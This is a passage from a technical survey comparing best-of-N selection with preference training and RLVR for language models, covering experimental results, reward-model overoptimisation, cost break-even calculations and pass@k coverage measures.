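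The anchor's weights are a running average of the policy's weights, moving 2% of the way toward them at each step. In a test on Gemma 7B, this raised the reward as quickly as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, with a clearly lower KL divergence. J-BOND also achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, at all four penalty strengths tested, from 0.001 to 1. Google used J-BOND for the released Gemma 1.1 models. The 7-billion-parameter model outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct in safety and instruction following, but the two models differ in much more than their preference training.

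In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when best-of-N is repeated. If no round mixes the base policy back in, the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring answers. If each round does mix some of it back in, the process can settle at an equilibrium policy. No other policy then makes a better trade-off between the log of its win rate against the equilibrium policy and its KL divergence from the base policy.

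Their method, WIND (for "win rate dominance"), drops the logarithm and aims directly for the policy that satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{w(y)/\beta}$$

where $w(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats an answer from $\pi$ itself. When $\beta$ is small, this policy is very close to the equilibrium of repeated best-of-N. WIND draws two answers to each prompt and asks a judge which is better. It then fits the model by squared error to a target that combines the current policy, the base policy and the result of the comparison. One comparison is a noisy estimate of a win rate, but the average minimises squared error, so the model learns the win rate from many such pairs without drawing several opponents for each answer.

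Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, on 20,000 prompts per round. They compared WIND with their own variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, a related method that does draw several opponents. GSM8K scores are accuracies in percent, and MT-Bench scores are GPT-4's ratings of conversations.

| Method | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 3 | MT-Bench, round 1 | MT-Bench, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
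| J-BOND variant | 76.1 | 76.1 | 7.86 | 7.78 |
| SPPO | 75.4 | 74.9 | 8.03 | 7.91 |
| WIND | 75.8 | 77.2 | 7.99 | 8.20 |

WIND was the only one of the three to improve on both tests, and it took less time to run than SPPO. But the differences are small, and SPPO did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The J-BOND variant's results show that a further round does not reliably help.

### What goes wrong over many rounds

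The rule that $M$ rounds equal best-of-$N^M$ assumes perfect imitation. If each round at $N=4$ only matches perfect selection among three answers, ten rounds correspond to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ draws, about 6% of the ideal $4^{10}$. The loss in score is much smaller because returns diminish quickly. With Gaussian scores, the expected best score falls from about 4.9 to 4.3 standard deviations above the mean.

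Rare answers are a harder problem. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a probability of one in a million. Five perfect rounds at $N=4$ would raise this to about one in a thousand, but the 20 answers drawn in those rounds would include it only 0.14% of the time. In nearly every case, training would have to make the answer more likely by generalising from other answers and other prompts, because the answer itself would never have been drawn. Ten rounds of training therefore can't replace a million draws when the good answer has little in common with what the model usually writes.

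Further rounds also help only if the model's answers vary. If all four candidates are the same, another round changes nothing. Some loss of variety is intended, since best-of-N moves probability onto high-scoring answers. But training can also accidentally stop the model from generating some good answers, especially with backward KL, and later rounds cannot select them.

Errors in the reward model accumulate too. An earlier section described a reward model that misjudged an unusual 1% of answers, so that best-of-10,000 did worse than a single draw. Seven perfect rounds at $N=4$ would go past that point, because they are equivalent to best-of-16,384, even though no round compares more than four answers. Sessa and colleagues say an advantage of the moving anchor is that developers don't have to choose $N$ in advance. But the length of training then plays the role of $N$, and developers still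 have to decide when to stop. Because imitation is imperfect, a trained model, unlike true best-of-N, may also drift towards answers that the previous policy hardly ever gave.

### How much of the gain a trained model keeps

The most encouraging recent result comes from a search that uses no reward model. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reproduce a search that favours answers to which the model assigns high probability. The target gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^4$, which is the tilted policy for a reward of $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ and $\beta = 1/3$. The search extends 16 candidates by 64 tokens at a time. When their weights become too uneven, it drops candidates with low weights and copies those with high weights. Training then raises the probability of the finished answers in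 proportion to their weights, so the model learns from more than a single selected answer.

On 250 competition problems from MATH500, the untrained model solved 66.8% with one answer and 79.2% with the 16-candidate search, a gain of 12.4 points. After training, the model achieved 94% of that gain with one answer. This figure is approximate, because the standard error on differences in the team's main tests was about 2.9 points. Qwen2.5-Math is known to improve under many kinds of training, even with random rewards, but the team also found gains in other model families.

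The model learned much less of the sharpening than its accuracy suggests. If it had learned all of it, its token probabilities would have matched the original ones raised to roughly the fourth power. The measured exponents were between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on a training setting. The team made up some of the difference by drawing test answers at a temperature of 1/4, which sharpens each token's distribution. They also needed an extra loss term to stop models whose answers varied little from putting all their probability on one answer.

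Results are less favourable to training in control tasks, where a policy chooses actions instead of words. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) compares best-of-N with a policy trained to give a high-value action directly. On one task both reached 96% success, though the trained policy took longer. On another, best-of-N reached 91% and the trained policy stayed near zero. On a third, best-of-N rose to 40%, while the trained policy peaked at about 30% and then declined. The trained policy learned by following the gradient of the scoring function instead of imitating winners, and following the gradient can lead a policy to actions unlike any in the data.

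In *FASTER* (2026), another study of control, a policy trained to imitate the highest-scoring of $N$ actions did substantially worse than a method that learned to filter candidates. *FASTER* attributes this to the scoring function, which was still learning, so the highest-scoring actions kept changing. The results may not carry over to a language model trained with a fixed reward model and a fixed anchor, because that setup avoids this particular difficulty.

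### What the developer gains and gives up

The main gain is that the trained model needs only one sample per answer. Suppose a developer samples 16 answers to each of 100,000 training prompts, or 1.6 million in total. Compared with best-of-16 selection, the trained model then saves 15 samples on every user prompt, so it saves as many samples as the training round used after about 107,000 user prompts. In general, a round reaches this point after roughly as many user prompts as there were training prompts. Updating the weights takes additional compute.

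The training can also help on prompts it did not include. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained only on grade-school mathematics questions, so the MATH500 result shows some transfer to harder problems. Accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, also rose by up to 5.3 points.

In exchange, the developer gives up checking several answers to each new prompt. If the model imitated the selected answers perfectly on every prompt, quality would not suffer, because its single answer would have the same distribution as one selected from several. Answers get worse where the training does not generalise. A Sudoku solution, for example, is much easier to check than to find. Selection with a checker returns a correct solution whenever the model writes one, and the developer knows when every candidate has failed. A distilled model has to find the solution in one attempt, and training on solved puzzles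 may not have taught it how.

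## Selection and training compared on the same tasks

Few experiments compare best-of-N selection and preference training using the same base policy and reward model, and even these comparisons can be misleading. Selection usually generates N answers per prompt and the trained model only one, so selection uses far more computation at test time. If the same reward model is also used to evaluate the results, selection has an advantage because it returns the answer that this model scores highest.

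### WebGPT and AlpacaFarm

In the WebGPT experiments, Nakano and colleagues applied best-of-64 selection and PPO training to the same 175-billion-parameter model, which had learned to browse by imitating people, and used the same reward model for both. Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the base model's 68% of the time, and the PPO-trained model's answers to the base model's 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to gains of 0.75 and 0.32 reward points, so selection gained more than twice as much. The judges were independent of the reward model, but selection used more computation, running 64 attempts per question while the trained model ran one.

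The team offers several explanations besides the extra computation. With many attempts, the system can visit more websites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation-trained policies and best-of-N, so it may have been less reliable on PPO's answers. PPO also has settings that need tuning. When the team tuned the number of epochs and sampling temperature for the imitation-trained baseline, much of PPO's original lead over it disappeared.

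PPO did better than best-of-N two years later in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which compared the methods on everyday instructions. The base policy was LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. People chose between pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions, and the team used these choices to train one reward model for both PPO and best-of-N. Crowdworkers then compared each method's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 test instructions. The team also ran a simulated version, in which prompted language models replaced the people at every stage. The table gives win rates against Davinci003 in percent, with standard errors of 1.7 to 1.8 points.

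| Method | Human choices and judges | Simulated choices and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| DPO | not tested | 46.8 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 50.7 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuning on best-of-N winners | 45.7 | 41.9 |
| Base policy | 44.3 | 36.7 |

PPO's lead over best-of-1,024 with human judges is a little less than twice its standard error, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. PPO generated one answer per instruction, while best-of-1,024 generated 1,024, or about 824,000 for the whole test. Most of those answers were unnecessary, since best-of-16 had a human win rate of 51%.

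The crowdworkers were independent of the reward model but probably shared the preferences it had learned, because the training choices came from the same pool of people. They tended to like long answers. Answers averaged 278 characters from the base policy, 570 from best-of-16 and 637 from PPO. (The paper gives the PPO figure in tokens, but no answer could exceed 300 tokens.) Part of the gain for both methods may therefore come from length.

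The ranking of the two methods also depended on how consistent the preference labels were. When a single GPT-4 prompt both labelled the training preferences and judged the final outputs, best-of-1,024 did much better than PPO, and neither method showed overoptimisation. GPT-4's labels varied much less than people's. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse, which would especially harm selection from many samples. In earlier work with a synthetic gold reward, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning peaked slightly higher than best-of-N.

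### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) reports a small experiment with a similar design. It uses a variant of best-of-N called Best-of-Nash, which replaces scores with pairwise choices. For every pair of candidates, a preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer one to the other. The algorithm then finds a mixture of candidates that no single candidate would beat more than half the time, and returns a random draw from it. In one check with 64 candidates, a single answer beat all the others 74% of the time, and in those cases the algorithm returned that answer.

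The team applied this selector to 64 samples from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They then used the same preference model to train Qwen3-0.6B with Nash-MD, a reinforcement-learning method. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the outputs against reference answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset of general requests. The original model had a win rate of 34.2%, the trained model 41.5% and selection 50.5%.

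The judge was independent, but selection used 64 generations and 2,016 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Training ran for one epoch, and the paper reports only one setting, so a better-tuned run might come closer. The evaluation used 100 prompts per dataset, so the standard error of the nine-point difference could be as high as five points.

Hosseini and colleagues also compared selection with an existing DPO model on summarisation. Best-of-Nash with 64 draws raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter base policy from 62.9% to 73.5%, close to the win rate of the model's DPO version. However, the DPO model was trained on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, which are not summarisation datasets, so a model trained on preferences between summaries might have done better. On HelpSteer2, ordinary best-of-128 with a Bradley-Terry reward model raised the same base policy's win rate from 47% to 64%, but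 that test included no trained policy for comparison.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) is unusual in comparing methods at equal test-time computation. Its method, QAlign, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk in which each new answer depends on the current one, to approach the tilted policy without changing any weights. QAlign did better than DPO-trained models even when those models could use as much computation. It also did better than best-of-N, so the result supports test-time methods in general more than best-of-N in particular.

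In molecular design, scoring can take most of the compute, because each score may require a long simulation. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) compares searching with a fixed model to fine-tuning the model during the search. Fine-tuning did better for the same number of scoring calls, since each score could improve all later candidates. Its advantage grew as each score took more compute. Selection from a fixed language model has the same limitation as searching with a fixed molecular model, because the scores of rejected answers don't improve later ones. But updating a large language model takes far more compute than updating a small molecular one, so fine-tuning could have less of an advantage there.

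None of these experiments shows that either method is better in general. Selection did better in WebGPT and in the Qwen experiment, where it had 64 times as many generations, and PPO did better in AlpacaFarm despite having far fewer generations than selection. To isolate the effect of computation, a study would need to draw the same number of responses from the trained model and select among those too.

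### Selection on top of a trained model

In the ideal case where the reward model's scores for the base policy are Gaussian, the gains from training and selection add up. The tilted policy's scores are then also Gaussian, with a higher mean and the same standard deviation, so best-of-64 would add 2.34 standard deviations to the average score of either policy.

Nakano and colleagues found that the gains did not add up in this way. PPO training improved the answers when the system generated one per question, but made little difference when it selected among many. They give two possible reasons. First, PPO made the policy's answers less varied, which reduces the gain from selection. If training halves the standard deviation of the scores, best-of-64 adds only half as many points. Second, both steps optimise against the same reward model, so selection after training may increasingly favour answers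 that this model overrates.

Selection still seems to have helped the PPO-trained model considerably. If the trained and untrained models were about equally good after selection, both were about 0.75 reward points above the base policy. PPO alone was only 0.32 points above it, so selection would have added about 0.43 points, which corresponds to a 61% win rate over the trained model's single answers. This estimate assumes that the combined test also used 64 draws and that the Bradley-Terry model holds.

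Search also still improved results after fine-tuning in the molecular experiments, whether scoring took few resources or many. A developer with a trained model can test whether selection adds anything by drawing several answers to each of a few hundred prompts and having an independent judge compare the selected answers with single draws.

### When training becomes cheaper

Selection requires $N-1$ extra generations and $N$ scorings for every query, while the developer pays for training once. If training costs $T$, a generation costs $g$ and a scoring costs $s$, the two methods cost the same after

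$$Q^* = \frac{T}{(N-1)\,g + N s}$$

queries. Suppose that a generation costs 0.2 cents, a scoring 0.05 cents and training 20,000 dollars. These prices are invented for illustration.

| $N$ | Extra cost per query | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 cents | 2,500,000 queries |
| 16 | 3.8 cents | about 526,000 queries |
| 64 | 15.8 cents | about 127,000 queries |

At $N=16$, a service with 10,000 queries a day would break even in under eight weeks. If the developer must retrain every month because the base model or the product changes, selection would remain cheaper at that volume. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) applies the same formula to AI agents, dividing the one-time cost of collecting demonstrations by the saving per task.

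The calculation assumes that both methods give equally good answers, which the experiments above rarely show. It also leaves out the cost of the reward model, which counts against selection in a comparison with DPO. If the reward model costs 5,000 dollars, the break-even at $N=16$ falls to about 395,000 queries. The calculation also omits staff time, which can favour selection because selection has fewer settings to tune.

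The compute needed for training also varies greatly. In AlpacaFarm, most methods trained in under two hours on one machine with eight GPUs, and generating samples for best-of-N and for fine-tuning on its winners used the most compute. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) does a similar break-even calculation and notes that changes in throughput or configuration shift the result.

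*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares extra samples with extra training data in a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, extra samples help more than extra data when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and their advantage shrinks as the task becomes harder.

### Making selection cheaper

Dropping weak candidates before they are complete can save computation. Suppose a system starts 64 answers of 200 tokens each, scores them after 50 tokens and continues only the better half. It generates 8,000 tokens instead of 12,800, or 37.5% fewer, but may discard an answer that starts badly and ends well. Sun and colleagues used early rejection in a 2024 method called speculative rejection, which Aminian and colleagues cite as a way to speed up best-of-N. Checking unfinished answers requires more calls to the reward model. *Reward-Shifted Speculative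 Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) identifies such calls as the main source of inefficiency in test-time methods of this kind.

A developer can also estimate from a few samples whether many more would help. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, observed that the upper end of the score distribution looks Gaussian even when the rest does not. Their method takes the top 10% of a small sample, computes the mean and standard deviation of those scores, and works out which Gaussian would have such a tail. It then predicts the best-of-N score as

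$$\hat\mu + \hat\sigma\, m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard Gaussian draws.

For example, suppose the ten highest of 100 scores have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.41. In a Gaussian distribution, the top tenth has a mean 1.755 standard deviations above the overall mean and a standard deviation 0.41 times the overall one. The fitted Gaussian therefore has a standard deviation of about 1 and a mean of about 1.75. The predicted score is 4.09 for best-of-64 and 4.58 for best-of-256, so the developer can decide whether half a point is worth generating 192 more answers. Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the predicted gain could easily be off by a quarter or more. The prediction is also for the reward model's score, not the true reward.

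Li and colleagues built a search method on this prediction. It writes several openings of 100 tokens, completes each one several times, and then uses its remaining completions on the opening with the highest predicted potential. On AIME 2024 competition problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method's total score was 338.1 with 500 completions, compared with 337.9 for best-of-1,000.

That figure may be unreliable, because the paper elsewhere gives 247.1 as the best-of-1,000 total for the same model and problems. It also reports a lower total for the new method on a 1-billion-parameter model with 1,000 completions (120.2) than with 500 (133.9). The method did better than best-of-N in every comparison at equal budgets, but the team measured reward scores, not correct answers. Most of the final candidates also share one opening, so a mistake in the first 100 tokens can affect nearly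 all of them.

When several prompts arrive together, a system can give more draws to those that benefit most. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) illustrates this with two prompts, one that the model answers correctly 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. With 25 draws each, the expected number of prompts with at least one correct answer is 1.72. If the system first draws ten answers to each and then gives the remaining 30 draws to a prompt that has no correct answer yet, the expected number rises to 1.87.

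For real reward models, Raman and colleagues' method uses the first draws to estimate the distribution of scores for each prompt, then assigns the remaining draws one at a time to the prompt with the largest expected gain. They tested it on 12 combinations of language model and reward model, with batches of five prompts and an average of 120 draws per prompt. It remained competitive with splitting 20% more draws equally among the prompts, a saving of about a sixth. The first stage used three-quarters of the draws, which left limited room for a larger saving. The reward model also judged the results, so the experiment measures how efficiently the method raises the score, not answer quality.

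For a single prompt, the system can generate answers one at a time and stop when another is unlikely to be worth its price. If $b$ is the best score so far and $c$ is the price of another draw in reward points, it should continue as long as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, \hat r(y) - b)\big] > c$$

With Gaussian scores and a penalty of 0.0085 standard deviations per draw, the rule is to stop at the first answer that scores more than two standard deviations above the mean. This takes 44 draws on average and gives an average score 2.37 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-N needs about 69 draws to reach the same average, so the stopping rule uses roughly a third fewer draws. These figures assume a known score distribution. In practice, the system has to estimate the distribution from the draws, which reduces the saving.

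A related method also shows diminishing returns. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion* tested a system that repeatedly revises an answer with guidance from an evaluator. Two revisions raised its success rate from 60.3% to 68.1%. The third corrected 10.1% of the wrong answers but made 5.8% of the correct ones wrong, and the success rate fell slightly because there were more correct answers than wrong ones. The fourth raised it to 68.8%. Stopping after two revisions would have saved 37% of the computation that four required and lowered the final success rate by 0.7 percentage points.

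Sequential stopping saves computation but can make users wait longer, because it generates answers one after another instead of in parallel. Raman and colleagues therefore limited their method to two rounds of generation.

### Practical differences in deployment

Hosseini and colleagues point out that selection works with a model available only through an API. The developer can also turn selection off at once. They can undo training by returning to the old weights, but this removes everything the training changed, including the improvements.

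Selection also lets each user have a different scorer while everyone shares one language model. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested this with a ranking model that learns individual preferences. On all nine datasets, the ranking model's choices from 64 candidates overlapped more with reference texts than those of four general reward models. On some datasets of short texts, the general reward models did no better than taking a single answer, or did worse. Training a separate policy for each user would give similar flexibility, but the developer would have to store and serve many sets of weights.

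Selection affects only the calls that pass through it. Users of another application that calls the model directly get unselected answers, and so does anyone who runs their own copy of the weights. A developer who relies on selection to filter out harmful answers therefore has to control all access to the model, whereas the effects of training stay in the weights wherever the model runs.

Even if the hardware can generate all the answers at once, the user has to wait for the longest one. If answer lengths are Gaussian with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, the longest of 16 averages about 288 tokens, so generation takes about 44% longer. The system must then score the answers before showing anything, whereas a trained model can display its first words immediately, which matters in a chat. Selection also uses more memory, because the system stores intermediate data for every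 unfinished answer and usually has to keep the reward model loaded too.

Best-of-N selection is particularly difficult for agents that act in the world, because it needs complete candidates to compare. WebGPT could safely make 64 attempts at a question because it could only search and follow links. An agent that sends emails or makes purchases cannot carry out 16 versions of a task and then keep the best one. Selection would require a simulated environment or a way to score plans before acting on them, whereas a trained policy can make a single attempt.

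## Problems the base model rarely solves

Most of the comparisons so far used tasks on which the base policy gives a reasonable answer fairly often. On hard problems, best-of-N can fail because none of the N answers is right or because the selector ranks a wrong answer above a right one. Training can make right answers more common, but only if some turn up during training for the policy to learn from.

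### The chance of drawing a right answer

If each answer is right with probability $p$ and the selector is perfect, best-of-N succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

At $p = 0.01$, 100 draws give a 63% chance of success. Reaching a 50% chance takes about $0.69/p$ draws, which is 69 at $p = 0.01$ and about 693,000 at $p = 0.000001$. If each answer costs a quarter of a cent, a 50% chance of solving the harder problem costs about 1,700 dollars.

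Results for a whole benchmark look smoother because $p$ differs from problem to problem. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems with at least one right answer rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. One explanation is that $p$ varies over many powers of ten, so each tenfold increase in samples solves about the same number of new problems.

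No selection rule can escape this dependence on the base policy, which is why coverage appears in the regret bounds of Huang and colleagues.

### The chance of recognising it

Suppose that 1% of answers are right, and that a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. More draws make it likelier that some answer passes, but they do not change this ratio. In general, if the checker accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right with probability

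$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With the same checker and $p$ equal to one in a million, only one accepted answer in 10,000 is right. To be 99% sure of an accepted answer, the developer would need a checker that passes no more than about one wrong answer in 100 million. A program that verifies formal proofs may be that reliable, but a handful of unit tests is not. At $p = 0.01$, adding an equally reliable second checker raises the ceiling from 50% to 99% if its errors are independent of the first one's.

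Reward models give graded scores, so the highest-scoring right answer has to beat the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this contest. Suppose that both groups' scores are Gaussian, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ for right and wrong answers and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. A higher mean for right answers makes selection improve at first. If wrong answers have the larger spread, however, they win in the end. The best wrong score catches up with the best right one after roughly $N^\star$ draws, where

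$$\log N^\star = \frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If the means are one point apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, $N^\star$ is about 3,000. If half of all answers are right, accuracy in this example peaks much earlier, at about 74% after a few dozen draws, and falls to about 63% by 3,000.

The formula also leaves out $p$, and this omission matters most on hard problems. In the same example, any given score is at most about three times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, so selection can multiply the odds of being right by at most about three. If 1% of the base policy's answers are right, best-of-N with this reward model is right at most about 3% of the time.

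Even when best-of-N selection converges on right answers as $N$ grows, its failure rate falls only as a power of $N$, while a perfect selector's falls exponentially. Yano and colleagues tested their account on 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem, using 10,000 answers for each pairing. They scored the answers with six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench 2. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and the gap between best-of-N and a perfect selector often widened as $N$ grew.

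They also propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two overlapping Gaussians to the scores, treats the higher one as the scores of right answers, and estimates $N^\star$ from the fit. With one of the reward models, the rule improved accuracy on the problems where best-of-N declined, and it used fewer samples. The rule is less suited to rarely solved problems. At $p = 0.01$, the first 32 draws contain no right answer 72% of the time, and in those cases the higher Gaussian describes only wrong answers.

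### Reinforcement learning and the reach of the base model

In mathematics and programming, developers often train with a checker in place of a reward model, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In theory, it should overcome low coverage easily. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the tilted policy is right with probability

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

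If the base policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.05$ solves it 99.8% of the time.

Real training starts with the same coverage problem as best-of-N, because it has to sample a right answer before it can reinforce one. A GRPO group whose answers are all wrong gives no training signal, because their rewards are equal. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calculates that a group of eight contains no right answer 92.3% of the time at $p = 0.01$. If $p$ were one in a million, only one group in 125,000 would contain a right answer.

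*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether training helps with problems the base model rarely solves. It used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right, to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on benchmarks from grade-school questions to AIME, a hard American competition. The trained models were better at $k = 1$, but the base models caught up by the time $k$ reached the tens or hundreds, then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at $k = 128$. Programming and visual reasoning showed similar trends.

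On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost all of the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample but does not add new ones.

Training can raise average accuracy while lowering coverage. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

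Zhou attributes such losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely, between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Until training samples a right answer to one of these problems, updates on other problems change the shared weights and can make a right answer even less likely. To test this, Zhou drew eight base-model answers to each training problem and, if none was right, replaced the usual update with a penalty for moving away from the base model. For Qwen2.5-7B, this improved both pass@1 and coverage at large $k$ over ordinary GRPO, which supports the explanation.

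Results from 2026 suggest that the loss of coverage is often small. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with ordinary RLVR, and pass@256 fell by an average of only 0.5 points. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and drew hundreds of answers to each of 120 AIME problems. The table gives their results in percent.

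| Policy | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| GRPO-trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Base model with some of the trained model's tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The trained model leads by eight points with 16 draws and loses its lead only at 256. The base model's coverage therefore helps only someone who can draw hundreds of answers and check them reliably.

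For the last row, Zhang and colleagues ran both models at every position and compared their most likely next tokens. They used the trained model's choice when the two differed and sampled from the base model otherwise. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. In the main run, with 16 answers per problem, this method recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1.

At 256 draws, the mixture beat the trained model by 0.8 to 11.0 points (95% interval). Its lead over the base model was less certain, because the interval of −0.3 to 10.7 points includes zero. The trained model's choices therefore seem useful on problems that it does not solve. Zhang and colleagues caution that the experiment does not show that training created solutions unavailable to the base model.

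### Sampling instead of training

If RLVR mostly makes likely solutions more likely, a better sampler might do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method, power sampling, targets the base policy's probabilities raised to the fourth power, the same target that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues later trained a model to imitate. It needs neither a reward model nor a checker. It writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens and tries ten revisions after each block. For each revision, it picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new text based on the two versions' probabilities.

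The table gives accuracy in percent, with one final answer per problem. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. "Low temperature" means ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1/4. GRPO training used only mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
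| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen model, power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and science and did better on programming, but it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH500, lowering the temperature gave about three-quarters of power sampling's gain with no extra computation. The Phi results are weaker evidence, because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse, so a better training run might have helped much more. Power sampling also kept its advantage over GRPO when Karan and Du drew several answers, and it matched the base model's coverage at large $k$.

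Power sampling's gains may come from simple selection. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that power samplers do not reach their target distribution at practical budgets. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, low-temperature sampling scored 63.1% and a recent power sampler scored 70.6%. A simpler method scored 70.0% by generating 16 answers in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, replacing the rest with copies of the four most probable. Ordinary best-of-N, which ranked answers by average log-probability per token, scored 67.2%.

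*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports the opposite, that choosing the most probable of 32 answers is consistently weaker than power sampling. The scoring rule may explain part of the disagreement. In Talwar and colleagues' experiment, best-of-N fell to 62.6% when answers were scored by total log-probability, which favours short answers.

Sharpening helps much less when the right answer is improbable. On AIME 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% with power sampling and 10.0% with ordinary sampling, while the GRPO-trained model scored 23.1%. On AIME 2025, power sampling scored 13.8%, about the same as always taking the most likely token. Even on MATH500, where power sampling raised average accuracy, it solved slightly fewer of the 500 problems at least once in eight attempts than ordinary sampling did (400 compared with 408).

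Giving more weight to probable answers can also make consensus less accurate. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) compared plain consensus among eight answers with a version weighted by probability. The weighted version did worse in all six tests on competition mathematics and physics, by 1.8 to 18.5 points.

### What pass@k measures

The claim that base models cover more problems rests on pass@k, which counts lucky guesses as solutions. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a set of probability questions that has only 30 different answers. The base model answered every question correctly at least once in 8,192 draws, but guessing uniformly among the 30 answers would score nearly 100% at $k = 256$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would score 23% at 256 draws. A base model may also get more lucky hits than a trained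 model because its answers vary more. In the AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 16 base-model answers contained 9.4 different results on average, compared with 8.0 for the trained model.

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$. For $k = 256$, the average threshold under this weighting is only 0.4%, so pass@256 mostly reflects whether a model ever succeeds. On a harder version of the probability questions, the base model had the higher pass@k at very large $k$, but its coverage dropped sharply once they required success in at least 2.5% of attempts.

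Guessing does not explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the base model could solve, and found at least one valid solution in five of the six clear cases. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Another proposed measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts a correct answer only if a language model also approves its reasoning, so it again relies on an imperfect checker. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites a study in which leading models judged as flawless up to half of a set of solutions that reached correct answers through invalid reasoning.

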